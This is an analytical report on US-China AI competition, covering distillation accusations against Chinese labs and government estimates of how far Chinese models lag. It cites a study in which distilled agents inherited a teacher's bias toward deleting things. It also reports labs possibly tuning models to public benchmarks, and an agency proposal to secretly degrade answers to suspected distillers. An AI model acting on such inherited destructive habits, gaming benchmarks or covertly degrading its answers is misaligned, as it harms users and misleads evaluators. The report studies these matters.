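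Open weights offer one way around this limit, because Chinese models can run on chips in other countries. But then much of the benefit goes to those countries. Wu, who otherwise favors the comparison with manufacturing, says it does not hold for open models. China kept its lead in manufacturing because the supply chain stayed in the country, whereas an open model can run on someone else's chips and learn from someone else's data. An American firm that adapts Kimi for its own business gets the productivity gain. China may still gain influence. Luong warns that if developers everywhere build on Chinese models, those models could shape their data formats and security practices.

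Small models in Chinese factories offer another way around the limit, and there the gains do stay in China, but it is unclear how large they are. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong that uses AI to analyze camera images for quality inspection. The system reduced equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saves more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. That helps the factory but is little evidence of a national advantage. Tang Jie, a cofounder of Z.ai, has called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered", which would weaken the loop between factories and models. Humanoid robots are also at an early stage. According to MERICS (2026), a German institute that studies China, they mostly do limited tasks in trials at particular sites, and their cost would have to fall by at least half for them to make commercial sense.

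Factories in other countries can download the same small models. If China gains more from them, that will be because it has more factories and better access to their data, not because its models are cheaper.

### Where "good enough" isn't enough

Ameya Kanitkar, cofounder of Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75 percent of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. American models keep an advantage on the most complex tasks. If every task cost the same on a given model, a company that moved 75 percent of its work from an American model to a Chinese one would cut its bill by 60 percent. It would still need the American model for the rest, and would have to know in advance which tasks were too hard for the Chinese one.

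Shrinking a model makes the problem worse. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models, and Epoch AI compared their scores. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 97.3 percent for R1. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 49.1 percent, compared with 71.5 percent for R1. Small models have improved since, but these results show that a small model can score nearly as well as a large one on easier work and still fall well short on harder work.

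How much the wide use of AI matters depends on what a country wants to lead in. Ding's theory is about economic growth, and Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that it applies less to other ways AI could affect national security. Millions of competent models running in factories can't replace one that finds software flaws no other model can find. But in manufacturing, a small improvement in many factories may be worth more than a large one in a few laboratories.

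The argument is therefore compatible with an American lead in quality, which its defenders generally accept. Chan told Congress that American models have a clear lead in overall performance, but argued that China is running different races. The chip shortage makes such a lead likely, because a lab with less compute cannot run as many experiments or train models as large. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese labs may be aiming for a different balance between capability and cost.

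Defenders disagree about how much efficiency can achieve. The Brookings commentary credits it with bringing one DeepSeek model close to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on complex tasks, so a widening gap in quality would be evidence against its version of the argument. Wu's version would still hold if the gap widened, unless most customers started needing work that only the best models can do.

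## The case that Chinese models owe their quality to copying American ones

If Chinese labs trained their models on answers from American ones, part of the efficiency that Azhar and Petrovic estimated comes from American work that the Chinese labs did not have to repeat. This explanation of China's position requires both that Chinese labs distilled American models on a large scale and that their own models would be much worse without that data. The public evidence is far better for the first claim than for the second.

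### How distillation works

In the original method, from a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "therefore" a probability of 60 percent and "so" 30 percent, the student learns both numbers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that this is impossible with most closed models because their developers don't show customers the probabilities. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) defines the more limited version that is still possible. The student's developer sends prompts and gets back text, but has no access to the teacher's weights, probabilities or training data, so the student learns only that the teacher wrote "therefore".

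The accusations against Chinese labs concern this second version, which Lambert prefers to call training on synthetic data. It has four steps:

1. The developer assembles prompts. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, puts a typical set at around a million and says that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part.
2. The teacher answers them.
3. The developer filters the answers. For a coding task, it can run each program against tests and throw away those that fail.
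4. The student trains on the remaining answers by predicting each next token, as in pretraining.

For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the last step adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

−log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) − … − log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token, given everything before it. The total is small when the student would have been likely to write the same answer.

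According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a lab can also use the teacher in reinforcement learning, either to write tasks for the student to practice on or to score the student's attempts.

Leading labs routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, Anthropic notes. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who has led the US government's accusations, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models, according to LawAI. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American startup, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, Gordon reported. The dispute is about closed models, whose owners forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs.

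### What a student can and can't learn

A model trained on another model's answers easily picks up its style, which Lambert gives as the reason some Chinese models tell users that they are Claude. It can also learn how to lay out a solution, which is useful when a lab enters a field where it has little data of its own. Lambert's example is CritPt, the benchmark of research-level physics, on which American labs are far ahead. A Chinese lab could collect an American model's answers to similar problems and use them as initial training data for its own model.

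Students can also pick up habits of action. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained models on the outputs of agents biased toward deleting things. Students with 8 billion parameters, taught by a model of the same size, chose deletion 35.5 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 1.2 percent. The rate varied from 8.8 to 59.8 percent across three training runs, always above the baseline but hard to predict.

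Broad knowledge transfers less well, at least to small student models. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse than the full-sized ones on tests that require recalling many facts. This limit matters less for a model as large as Kimi K3.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious obstacle for a lab trying to reach the frontier. A model has to learn from its own attempts, and Lambert says generating them takes most of the compute. Distilled answers give the student model a starting point, but the lab still has to build practice environments and run the training. Lambert therefore thinks distillation matters less than it did before labs scaled up reinforcement learning.

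Anthropic's Jacob Klein also said that reinforcement learning is increasingly critical, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that distillation lets a competitor extract the capabilities it produces, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Both conclusions can be partly right. A worked solution from Claude contains some of what Claude learned by trial and error, but it doesn't show the student model how to recover from errors that Claude would never make.

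### The accusations

American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of copying American models since at least the release of DeepSeek R1. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people with suspected links to DeepSeek take large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. When R1 came out, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

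Anthropic gave the first detailed figures on February 23, 2026. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million prompt-and-answer exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell access to in China. It said technical details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. The company published totals and descriptions, but not the records outsiders would need to check them.

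On April 23 Kratsios issued a White House memo alleging "industrial-scale" campaigns, mostly from China, that let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On July 22, six days after Moonshot launched K3, he said the government had information that the company had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop it, Chiacu of Reuters reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said he was considering sanctions on Moonshot, according to Nusca's *Anthropic Fable, Moonshot K3, and AI's growing 'industrial distillation' problem* (2026).

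The broadest accusation came on September 8, when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued joint advisory AA26-251A. The agencies accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. The table compares their claims, as reported in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, with Anthropic's figures.

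| Company | Anthropic, February 2026 | US agencies, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Took data on reasoning and reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Ran campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok from late 2024 |
| Alibaba | – | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen |
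| StepFun | – | Took reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | – | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies also wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They added that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training a model leaves out the cost of acquiring distilled data. But the number of tokens a company collected is evidence of its effort, and the data may have improved its models only a little.

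The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government's role, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Anthropic had said in February that it had no evidence of direct government coordination.

### The denials and the dispute over dates

China's government rejects the accusations. A spokesperson for its embassy in Washington called the claims about K3 "entirely unfounded". After the September advisory, Mao Ning of the foreign ministry credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. According to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times, the ministry also defended distillation as a neutral technique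 that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese companies. The agencies acknowledge that distillation is common in the industry. The Chinese responses don't address the specific claims about accounts and exchanges.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, argued from the timing. He joked that his company must have trained K3 in 15 days, since Fable 5 "went public on July 1" and K3 came out on July 15 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). But Axios and Nusca put Fable 5's release in June, and scaling01 counted a gap of 37 days.

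That is still far too short to train a model like K3 from scratch, though it would leave time to add some distilled data near the end. Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. But Lambert describes a long process of filtering and reinforcement learning after the data is collected. He thinks Fable 5, as a teacher model, probably had no effect on K3.

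The agencies allege that Moonshot distilled 18 American models for Kimi K2 and K3, so the accusation against it doesn't depend on Fable 5 alone. The older models had been available long enough for distilling them to have made a difference. The timing fits worst for Fable 5, the newest and most impressive model, which Kratsios chose for his accusation.

Several experts whom Shen cites objected that copyright doesn't protect an AI model's output, so using it isn't theft. CyberScoop points out that American AI companies themselves face lawsuits over the data they trained on. These are fair points about law and consistency, but they are irrelevant to how much of K3's quality came from Claude.

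### McGuire's argument and Anthropic's

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks distillation contributes a great deal to the quality of Chinese models. In an interview by the council's president (Froman and McGuire, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*), he argues that it lets companies skip a significant part of an enormously expensive training process "at effectively no cost". As evidence, he says that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and that its language resembles that of Fable 5. He thinks Chinese labs use every available means to stay only six to eight months behind, and depend more and more on American technology to do so.

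Neither sign shows how much K3 gained from copying. A model that calls itself Claude was probably trained on text by Claude, but a fairly small amount could be enough to teach it the name. Some of that text could have come from public web pages, which now contain a lot of Claude's writing. The resemblance to Fable 5 might come from older Claude models with a similar style.

"No cost" is an exaggeration too. At Fable 5's July price of $50 per million output tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost $5 million. That is cheap for a leading lab, but the lab must still do the rest of the training itself. McGuire accepts that distillation covers only part of the process.

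Anthropic's argument is mainly about export controls. In its February post, it wrote that Chinese labs' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", and argued that they therefore don't prove that chip restrictions fail. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May on competition between the two countries, argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead because governments will soon be able to use AI for repression on an unprecedented scale. It describes one scenario for 2028 in which the United States secures its lead in compute and another in which authoritarian governments set the rules for AI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

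*Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, disputes seven of the paper's assumptions, including that the next two years will decide the competition. Ding recalls that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and asks why the date has moved to 2028.

Nearly everyone making or denying these accusations has something to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic has long lobbied for the chip controls that its findings support. American companies have to earn back billions in training costs, and Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that rivals who distill their models can undercut them. The US government issued its September advisory weeks before planned talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, while Beijing wants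 the world to credit Chinese self-reliance. Even Lambert has built open models with the help of synthetic data. These interests don't make Anthropic's figures wrong, and it is best placed to count requests to Claude. There is more reason to doubt its claim about how much Chinese labs gained, because it can't observe their training.

### How much capability the data buys

Lambert estimated the amount of training data from Anthropic's count of exchanges. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax alone collected about 100 billion. By comparison, Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens for the same stage of training in Olmo 3, an American open model, and he says ten times as much would have been reasonable. He concludes that the two Chinese companies had enough data to improve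 their post-training meaningfully.

He calls the effect on DeepSeek negligible. By his rule, its 150,000 exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. Epoch AI reports that 4 billion were enough to distill R1 into other models, but a model that has never learned to reason at length has far more to gain from such data than one from a lab that already builds strong reasoning models.

*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) directly measures the effect of copying by training an open-weight Qwen model on data derived from the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. It varies the number of queries and tests the Qwen model on two sets of problems.

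| Queries to the teacher | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 67.0% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 77.6% | 43.7% |
| 15,000 | 80.8% | 44.5% |

Ten thousand queries cost $173, but the gains shrank quickly as queries were added. On MATH500, going from 5,000 to 10,000 queries added 10.6 points, and the next 5,000 added 3.2. The experiment is a poor guide to K3, because the researchers used at most 25,000 queries and a student much weaker than K3. No published experiment shows what a few million exchanges would add to a model already close to its teacher.

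Epoch AI's estimate that distillation could reduce the compute needed several-fold also rests on indirect evidence. One of its main pieces of evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Olmo 3's developers also used other methods, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on the saving from distillation.

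MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic counted, and Moonshot for about a fifth. If the amount of data from Claude largely determined a model's quality, MiniMax should have had the best Chinese model. Yet Moonshot built K3, and MiniMax didn't appear in Lambert's July ranking of the top eight labs. This suggests that what a lab does with the data matters more than how much it has, but the evidence is weak, because the count covers only one American company's models up to February and only the activity that the company detected.

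Lambert reached a similar conclusion from K3 itself, judging in Interconnects in July that distillation of closed American models contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Brookings treats distillation as only part of the explanation, partly because Chinese labs publish technical reports with real innovations that American AI leaders recognize. A lab can't get new designs such as Kimi Delta Attention from a teacher model's answers, which reveal almost nothing about how the teacher works inside. But a lab that invents a better design can still rely on distilled data to train the model.

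Bessent went further than the evidence when he said in September, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." Lambert offers a counterexample from Anthropic. The company's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was at one time better than the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of this to distillation from internal versions of Opus. A distilled model can surpass the model it learned from if its developer adds enough good training of its own.

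### Weak cyber scores as a possible trace

In a joint test by the British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did much worse at attacking software than its general scores would suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* proposes distillation as the reason. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced help with cyberattacks, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little of that help. A model trained on it would be good at the tasks Claude performs for the public but weak at those the filters block. The testers turned off such safeguards in the American models, so the results included abilities that Moonshot could hardly have copied.

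The same pattern could arise without copying if Moonshot had tuned K3 for well-known benchmarks. Some commentators accused Chinese labs of this when K3 came out, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Lambert also says Chinese labs approach benchmarks differently, which makes them look a bit closer to the frontier than they are. On this account, K3 did badly on the cyber tests because Moonshot hadn't prepared for them.

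If K3's weakness comes from distillation, it should be concentrated in subjects that American companies' filters block. If it comes from tuning, K3 should do worse on any unfamiliar test, including tests on subjects that Claude discusses freely. K3's low score on Humanity's Last Exam fits neither explanation well, because most of the exam's questions are harmless and the exam is famous enough to prepare for. Moonshot may instead have put most of its limited compute into coding and agents. The cyber results are therefore compatible with distillation but add little evidence for it.

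### Attempts to stop it

American companies have responded by watching for suspicious patterns of use and making it harder to copy their models' reasoning. Google began hiding Gemini's reasoning from users, probably to prevent copying, according to Lambert. Anthropic has tightened its checks on new accounts, shares technical indicators with other labs, and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate in April that companies have had mixed success in preventing misuse of their models, and that they have to balance prevention against easy access for customers.

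In his April memo, Kratsios promised to share information with companies and help them coordinate. Lawfare found these commitments underwhelming. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. In September the three agencies recommended that companies secretly give slightly altered answers to customers they suspect of distillation. The Next Web objected that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

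Kevin Xu, in Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, expects that even ending distillation completely would set Chinese labs back only temporarily. He argues that not every Chinese lab needs it, and that independent labs would suffer more than big technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi, which have valuable data of their own. The independent labs Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai built the top three open-weight models in October's ranking.

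McGuire and Lambert disagree about how much distillation contributes, but neither thinks the United States can fully prevent it. Both think chip restrictions are more effective, because a lab needs compute for all the training it can't copy.

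## How far behind Chinese models are on tests they could not prepare for

Training a model on the questions in a well-known test, or on similar ones, can raise its score without making it much better. A held-out test prevents this because its questions weren't public. Government testers in the United States and Britain have run both public and private tests on several Chinese models, and mostly put them four to eight months behind the best American models. That is longer than the "matter of weeks" that Fedasiuk saw after Kimi K3.

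### How CAISI turns test results into a lag

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. If students take different exams, counting correct answers favors whoever got the easier exam. Item response theory uses the record of who answered which questions correctly to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI treats models as the students and test tasks as the questions.

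In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gives the formula. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The chance rises toward 100 percent for easier tasks and falls toward zero for harder ones. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, choosing the abilities and difficulties that best matched the recorded successes and failures. It gave equal weight to five subjects: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

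CAISI reports ability in points, with every 200 points tripling the odds of solving a task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of error of 28 points. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by

3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

Suppose V4 Pro solves a task half the time, or at odds of 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then 12.5 to 1, so it solves the task 12.5 times out of 13.5, or about 93 percent of the time. The same calculation gives very different gaps for easier and harder tasks.

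| V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance of success | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 99.8% | 2.8 |
| 90% | 99.1% | 9.1 |
| 50% | 92.6% | 42.6 |
| 10% | 58.2% | 48.2 |
| 1% | 11.2% | 10.2 |

CAISI expresses the gap in months by comparing the Chinese model with earlier American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, so it was about eight months behind.

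The method gives each model a single ability score, which works badly for a model with uneven skills. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so the formula predicts it will beat V4 Pro on every kind of task, but V4 Pro did better on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of how large the latest jump was. V4 Pro was 199 points behind Opus 4.6, released in February, but 460 points behind GPT-5.5, released two and a half months later in April.

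### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

Two of the nine benchmarks that CAISI ran on V4 Pro were held out. CAISI wrote one of them, PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a working program in another programming language. The other was the "semi-private" set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which only a few outside organizations may have seen. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) added results for GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged was probably the best open-weight model when it was released in June.

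| Test | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | No | 44% | 42% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | – | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Yes | 32% | 39% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 99% | 100% |

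The Chinese models were close to GPT-5.5 in science and mathematics but far behind on both held-out tests. They were also far behind on the cybersecurity test, which is public, so secrecy can't be the only reason for the large gaps. Difficulty matters too, because GPT-5.5 had almost no room to pull ahead on tests where every model scored above 90 percent.

The two software tests allow a fairer comparison, since GPT-5.5 scored about 80 percent on both. V4 Pro trailed it by 7 points on the public test and by 34 on PortBench, the private one. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model that CAISI also tested, fell just as steeply, from 73 percent on the public test to 41 percent on PortBench. PortBench may therefore be harder for all weaker models. The results show that V4 Pro was well behind, but the wider gap on PortBench doesn't show that DeepSeek tuned its model for public tests any more than OpenAI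 tuned GPT-5.4 mini.

V4 Pro looked much closer to the frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's. In DeepSeek's technical report, it performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's tests put it about eight months behind.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so the lag was about six months. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench, a private software test, Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent. The 2-point difference between GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on that test is well within the margin of error, so the test does not explain GLM-5.2's shorter overall lag.

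The same pattern appeared in an earlier model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI (2025) found that it scored 89.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, almost level with GPT-5's 89.8 percent. But on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, it scored 40 percent to GPT-5's 73.5 percent.

### Cybersecurity

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a somewhat shorter lag in cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with earlier closed models and puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

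The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best closed models released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated company networks, in which a model has to plan and carry out a long sequence of steps without help. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse, scoring below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was already behind the frontier then. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

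The American models that GLM-5.2 matched also came out before a large jump in cyber ability. Two April models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the biggest gains that UK AISI had measured since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2 matched a February model in June, but that doesn't imply that a Chinese lab could also match the April models within four months.

Early results suggest that Kimi K3 trails the best American models in cyber capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in one simulated network, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the best American models had done so in six or seven of ten. K3 still improved on GLM-5.2, which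 reached step 11.

On a public test of exploiting known software flaws, K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3's overall cyber rating is based on this one test of 41 tasks, so its margin of error is wider than other models'. The agencies called their results preliminary and didn't name the American models in that average, which makes it hard to estimate how many months behind K3 is.

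### Independent estimates

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it measured how long there had been an American model better than that day's best Chinese model. The gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The longest gap came early. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024.

A later analysis by Epoch AI (2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones, and the best open models in it were Chinese. From January to May 2026, the open models were four months behind on average. That figure uses a generous rule that counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap on the same index was 8 points, or about seven months of progress, since Epoch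 AI has found that the best score rises by about 14 points a year.

The measured lag also depends on the date from which it is counted. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored above GPT-5, from August 2025, but below Gemini 3 Pro, from November. CAISI counts from the release of the model that was matched, in this case GPT-5, which gives a lag of more than eight months. Counting from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the model it failed to match, gives five. Epoch AI's method is closer to the second, so it would give shorter lags than CAISI's even with identical test results.

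Another independent analysis measured how long open models took to match closed models' scores on 17 benchmarks, 8 of them private. For example, DeepSeek R1 matched several of o1-preview's scores 4.3 months after OpenAI released o1-preview. In the first half of 2026, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. For the period since mid-2024, the results were almost the same when only Chinese open models were included.

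| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with American models | 6 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models, cybersecurity only | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese with American models since 2023 | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Open with closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Open with closed models, public tests | 4 to 6 |
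| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Open with closed models, private tests | 8 to 10 |

The estimates differ on whether the gap is shrinking. UK AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity had shrunk since 2025. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had since grown on both public and private tests. Both could be right, since Chinese labs may have narrowed the gap in cybersecurity while falling further behind elsewhere.

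Epoch AI thinks its own figure for the gap may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests. A plausible reason is that their developers work harder to raise public scores. But private tests could overstate the gap. Their owners often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faults in a host's software can make a model perform slightly worse.

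### How a 3 percent gap can be a lag of many months

Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of about 3 percent and CAISI's figure of eight months seem to contradict each other, but they measure different things.

Models that differ greatly on hard questions will score nearly the same on a benchmark made up mostly of easy ones. By CAISI's formula, GPT-5.5's twelvefold advantage in odds over V4 Pro raises its score by less than 3 percentage points on questions that V4 Pro solves 97 percent of the time, but by 43 points on questions that V4 Pro solves half the time.

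Percentage differences on Epoch AI's index depend on its scale, as they do for Arena scores. GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, only about 5 percent above GPT-5's 150.0, but OpenAI took more than eight months to make that gain. A lag in months is easier to interpret, but it depends on how quickly the leaders are improving. If American progress slowed, the same difference in ability would correspond to a longer lag.

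The choice of tasks can matter more than either. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it scored 55 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reported that Artificial Analysis said releasing the model's weights would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. Artificial Analysis then introduced its current, harder index, on which the same model scored 46 and was 12 points behind, four times the earlier gap.

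### The models released since the summer

Governments test models more slowly than developers release them. CAISI finished its report on GLM-5.2 on July 8, and its parent agency, NIST (2026), published it on July 17, a day after Moonshot launched K3. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro by early December, so the evidence on it comes from Moonshot and private testers.

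That evidence gives a wide range of lags. At its launch, K3.1 Pro ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra had come out only in September. On the newer Progress Index, K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American closed model 93 days after that model came out (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). American models can also have long lags. Amazon's open-weight Ergo took 177 days to reach the level of Claude Fable 5 on the same index.

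The current Intelligence Index suggests a larger gap for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Both scored 32 in October, 14 points below K3.1 Pro. But V4.1 Flash was built for low cost, so its score is weak evidence of how good a model DeepSeek could build.

A future cyber test of K3.1 Pro will be hard to interpret. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing its weights. A low score could therefore reflect that reduction as well as any weakness in the model's training.

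The date of a comparison also affects the result. Between late July and K3.1 Pro's launch, Chinese developers released only faster, cheaper models, as 佘 notes, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released stronger ones. During such a pause the lag grows by a day every day, then drops suddenly when the next Chinese flagship arrives. Averages over many months, such as Epoch AI's, are less sensitive to this timing.

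K3 may have been less of a break from the past than it seemed. *On Kimi K3*, a commentary on the model, reports that its preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index was "exactly on the Chinese trend line". On that evidence, Chinese models were improving at their usual rate, and K3 looked like a leap partly because it was larger than its predecessors and did especially well on popular benchmarks.

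Later forecasts point to a longer lag. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) put it at up to nine months, partly because of export controls and the American crackdown on distillation.

### Objections to CAISI's tests

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which also administers the export controls on chips. The department has an interest in the result because a large Chinese lag makes those controls look effective. DeepSeek has contested CAISI's choice of benchmarks in the past, according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026).

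CAISI answers that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and didn't choose them by their results. That rules out dropping the tests on which V4 Pro did well, but the set could still have favored American models from the start. CAISI already knew from its test of Kimi K2 Thinking that Chinese models were weakest in cybersecurity and at long software tasks, and PortBench tests long software tasks. But companies pay for that kind of work, so leaving it out would have been harder to defend.

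CAISI's estimate agrees with the 8 to 10 months that the independent analysis found on private tests. CAISI also published findings that favored DeepSeek, including that V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on most tests. Political bias therefore probably doesn't explain most of the lag.

Another objection is that outsiders can't inspect PortBench. CAISI has given only a short description of it and promised a longer one. Without the tasks, nobody else can check whether they contain errors or suit some models better than others. Publishing them would let developers prepare, so CAISI can't fully answer this objection while it still uses the test. It could let independent reviewers examine the tasks in confidence, or publish the tasks after replacing them.

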